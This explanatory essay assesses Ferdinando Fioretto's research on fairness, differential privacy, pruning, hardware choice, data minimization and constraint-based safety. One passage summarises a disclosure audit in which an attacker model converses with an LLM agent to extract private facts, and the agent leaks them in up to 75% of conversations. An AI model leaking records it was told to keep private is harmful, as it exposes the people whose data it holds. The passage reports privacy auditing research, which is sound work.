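These results suggest that joint training is not always necessary. A private model that closely matches an unfair ordinary model is still unfair, but the designer can often fix the unfairness in the ordinary model first, then add privacy and check each group's results again. Joint training seems most worthwhile when data are scarce, privacy is strict and no good pretrained model exists. A small lender with few applicants from some groups could easily be in that position.

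## What he asks of trustworthy AI

In a March 2024 essay for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, Fioretto asks people to consider fairness at every stage of an AI system, from the first idea through data collection and algorithm design to deployment and afterward. Training a model to be fair and private covers only one of these stages.

Fioretto argues that people need to trust decisions that affect their lives, such as who gets a job, and that this trust depends on fairness. No single measure captures fairness, and the common definitions often conflict. Privacy protection, the type of hardware and limits on computing power can each hurt some groups more than others, and these effects can compound. He concludes that unfairness can enter at any stage, so developers have to look for it at all of them.

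Fioretto concedes that "it's not possible to achieve perfect fairness", because bias is pervasive in society, and asks people working on AI to aim for continuous improvement. That is reasonable, but people have to choose a measure of fairness before they can tell whether a system is improving. In the earlier hiring example, choosing four people from each group improved demographic parity but worsened equality of opportunity.

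The link between fairness and trust has the least support. Fioretto calls fairness "a cornerstone of building trust and acceptance", but he describes no evidence that people trust fairer systems more. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a system treated everyone else, so people may well trust an unfair system or distrust a fair one. Fairness has more to do with whether a system deserves trust, but it isn't enough. Hiring surgeons by lottery would treat every group alike, but patients shouldn't rely on it because it ignores skill.

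### Smaller models and different chips

Fioretto's main example of a computing limit is pruning, which makes a model smaller and faster by removing some of its parameters. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to classify ethnicity from more than 20,000 photos of faces, then removed the parameters closest to zero. As they removed more parameters, average accuracy over ten runs held steady or rose for White faces (42% of the data) but fell sharply for the category "Others" (7%).

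The explanation resembles the one for private training. Pruning moves the parameters by some distance *d*, and a group's loss then rises by at most about

(size of the group's gradient) × d + ½ × (curvature of the group's loss) × d²

In a fully trained model, the groups' gradients cancel out once they are weighted by group size. If one group has 80% of the examples and the other 20%, the small group's gradient must be four times as large and point the opposite way. Ignoring curvature, if pruning changes the large group's loss by 0.01, it changes the small group's by 0.04 in the opposite direction. Small groups are therefore more exposed to changes in the model, but those changes can help them as well as harm them.

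The experiments are also less direct evidence of unfairness than they seem, because in most of them the groups are the categories the model predicts. A pruned model that predicts "White" in uncertain cases would be more accurate on White faces and less accurate on all the others. That is a fault, but a different one from a hiring model making more mistakes about Black applicants.

In one experiment the groups and the categories differed. A small network predicted ethnicity, and the team compared its accuracy across age groups, with and without a fairness constraint applied after pruning:

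| Parameters removed | Accuracy, ordinary pruning | Accuracy, with constraint | Gap between age groups, ordinary pruning | Gap, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 17.9 points | 17.2 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 18.6 points | 16.1 points |
| 70% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 15.2 points | 16.3 points |
| 90% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 13.4 points | 5.0 points |

With ordinary pruning, the gap was smallest when the team removed the most parameters, the opposite of what one would expect from the essay. The constraint narrowed the gap a lot at 90% but lowered accuracy by almost nine points, and it widened the gap slightly at 70%. Some of the gap may also have existed before pruning. *Balancing Act* (2023), by another team, therefore measures how much pruning changes each group's accuracy, which seems a better test of what pruning itself does.

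Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023) ran a more tightly controlled study of hardware. In *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, they trained the same models on four types of Nvidia chip, with the same random seeds, software versions and order of data. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers and split up calculations, and these tiny differences can change the final model. For each group, they measured the largest change in loss when they switched chips.

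On the photos of faces, the change was 0.122 for "Others" and 0.034 for White faces. On photos of celebrities, it was 0.23 for blond men, the smallest group, and 0.025 for women who weren't blond, the largest. The most convincing result is for photos of ships rather than people. When the team cut the number of ship photos in a set of everyday images to a fifth and kept everything else the same, the change for ships rose from 0.017 to 0.046.

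The effect on accuracy was modest. Switching chips changed some groups' accuracy more than others', by up to 1.91 percentage points on the everyday images and 2.34 on the celebrities. An extra penalty during training cut these differences to 0.77 and 0.94 points. The measure ignores whether accuracy rose or fell, so a group that does worse on one chip may do better on another. The choice of chip seems to make results for small groups less predictable rather than consistently worse.

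A model's fairness can depend on the chips used to train it, which is a problem for anyone deciding what to trust. A company can truthfully report that its model works well for every group, but a customer who retrains it on different chips may get worse results for one group. Nelaturu and colleagues warn about such claims.

### Whether the effects compound

Fioretto writes that constraints "intersect in ways that compound their impact on fairness". His example is a privacy measure that worsens biases already in the data, which involves only one constraint. Neither study tests a combination, since one varies pruning and the other varies the chip. Fioretto's publication list includes a 2024 paper on a case closer to a combination, in which developers simplify a model so that it takes less computation to run on encrypted data. The privacy requirement is the reason for simplifying, so the paper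 still covers a single change to the model.

The formula above suggests that the harms compound when pruning and privacy noise move the parameters in the same direction, because the curvature part grows with the square of the distance. If each moves the parameters by one unit in the same direction, the total distance is 2 and the harm is four times that of either alone. If they move the parameters at right angles, the squared distance is 2 and the harms add up. Random noise in a model with millions of parameters will be almost at right angles to any other change, so for noise added once to a finished model, addition looks more likely than compounding.

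Noise added throughout training could behave differently. It is a plausible guess that privacy and pruning compound each other's effects, but someone would need to test it by training four versions of a model (ordinary, private, pruned, and both private and pruned) and checking whether the last has a larger gap than the separate effects would predict.

### Fairness or redress

Jenny Davis, a sociologist then at the Australian National University, thinks fairness is the wrong goal. She presented this view in a 2022 tutorial at FAccT, the conference where Fioretto and Bowen gave theirs. According to the tutorial's abstract, fairness methods try to make models neutral by removing signs of race, class and gender, as if society already rewarded merit. In *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2022) argue that such corrections always fall short because they can't address inequality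 built into institutions. In their book *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) argue for replacing fairness with repair and redress.

Part of this objection does not apply to Fioretto, because his methods use people's group membership to find and correct gaps. The rest applies to his measures, which mostly compare a changed model or payment with the original, so preserving an unjust original counts as success. Someone seeking redress would start with the injustice. In the hiring example, they would ask why only two people from group B are qualified, and might have the employer train more people from that group.

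Redress also depends on good data. A government that wants to compensate a group has to find its members and measure their losses, and noise added for privacy could send the money to the wrong places. What the group is owed has to be decided politically, but methods like Fioretto's can support redress by helping to check that the group receives it.

### Advice for developers, agencies and legislators

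The essay's advice is very general. It doesn't specify which groups a developer should test or how large a gap to accept, and it doesn't propose any rules for legislators. Roberto Zicari's Z-Inspection, another FAccT 2022 tutorial, at least gives assessors a procedure. They set up an inspection, assess the system by working through scenarios of its use, and then resolve the problems they find.

Fioretto's pruning and hardware studies imply that developers should check each group's results again after shrinking a model or changing chips. More recently he has studied AI agents, which act for people and often have access to their private records. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) gave an agent a made-up person's records and told it which facts to keep private. A second model talked to the agent for up to 100 turns to try to extract one of those facts, while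 a third checked for leaks.

In the main tests, the agent leaked the fact in up to 75% of conversations. Each scenario had only 20 people, so 75% means 15 leaks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The agents also ran on a mid-sized model that is now well behind the best. The comparison with older tests is more useful. When the agent was scheduling job interviews, two earlier attack methods extracted nothing, while the new ones succeeded in 35% to 55% of conversations. A developer who had run only the earlier tests would have wrongly trusted the agent. The audit doesn't compare demographic groups, so it adds to Fioretto's work on privacy but not to his case about fairness.

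Fioretto's most relevant work for legislators concerns data minimization, the legal principle that organizations should collect and keep only the personal data they need. Fines for breaking it have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey he co-wrote. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024; FAccT 2025), which he also co-wrote, turns the principle into the mathematical problem of keeping as few entries in the dataset as possible without raising the model's loss by more than a set amount. The entries kept can differ from person to person, so a lender might keep one applicant's job history and another's age.

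The team could discard more than 80% of the entries in a dataset of 11,162 bank customers and lose only 2% in accuracy. Five runs of the same algorithm kept sets of entries that overlapped by at most 26%. A regulator would therefore struggle to say which data a company "needs", since many different selections work about equally well.

Discarding data also protected people less than lawmakers seem to have assumed. After most algorithms had removed about 80% of the data from images of handwritten digits, an attacker who already had the full images could still match nearly all of them to their reduced versions. The gap between the amount of data removed and the reduction in risk was smaller for the bank data. When the team also gave priority to hiding the digits' most identifying features, the risk fell by more than half with no further loss of accuracy. They conclude that designers shouldn't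 treat privacy as "an afterthought", which is close to the advice to plan for several goals together. Legislators could reasonably require companies to test whether people are still identifiable, as well as to collect less data.

Minimization may also affect groups unequally. An algorithm can drop many similar records, but it must keep the unusual ones, which are more likely to belong to minorities. Those people would then be more exposed in a data breach. Ganesh and colleagues raise this concern but leave it to future work.

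A 2025 University of Virginia fellowship that Fioretto shares with Max Biggs of the university's business school may give statistical agencies more specific advice. McCance reports in *UVA Darden LaCross AI Institute Awards Fellowships in AI Research* that they plan to study large surveys, find where errors and biases arise between data collection and decisions, and recommend remedies. Of all his projects, this one best fits the essay's call to look at the whole process, and it could also test whether the effects compound.

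Fioretto has also worked on a 2025 book about differential privacy. He released its first chapter, the source of the example about Rick's salary, in November 2024 (Fioretto, 2024). He returned to the essay's subject alongside his colleague David Evans in the UVa AIML Seminar's *Trustworthy AI/ML Panel* (2025), but only an abstract is available, and it doesn't give his views.

### What he means by safety

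In late 2024, Fioretto's home page described his work on trustworthy AI as "focusing especially on privacy and fairness". In his current biography, he names privacy and safety among his lab's main concerns and mentions fairness further down.

Fioretto mostly uses "safety" to mean that a model's output obeys stated constraints. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, uses the word for designing non-toxic molecules and planning collision-free paths. The description of his course *Constrained-Aware Generative AI* extends the idea to language models, treating safety and compliance with policies as requirements that a system can check.

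Much of this work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an image, a molecule or a path. Fioretto's group builds the constraints into those steps. If a robot's draft path runs through a wall, the method can move the path to the nearest free space before refining it further. His 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, was about models that do this without retraining. In May, Fioretto (2026) announced new papers on constrained generation, including one on writing code.

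This approach works best when someone can write the danger as a rule. A collision is easy to define, but toxicity is harder because a molecule can pass a computer's test and still harm a patient. Fairness may be harder still, since Fioretto thinks no single metric can capture it. He also uses "safety" in a much narrower sense than researchers who worry about AI systems escaping human control, and he doesn't appear to have taken a public position on that risk.
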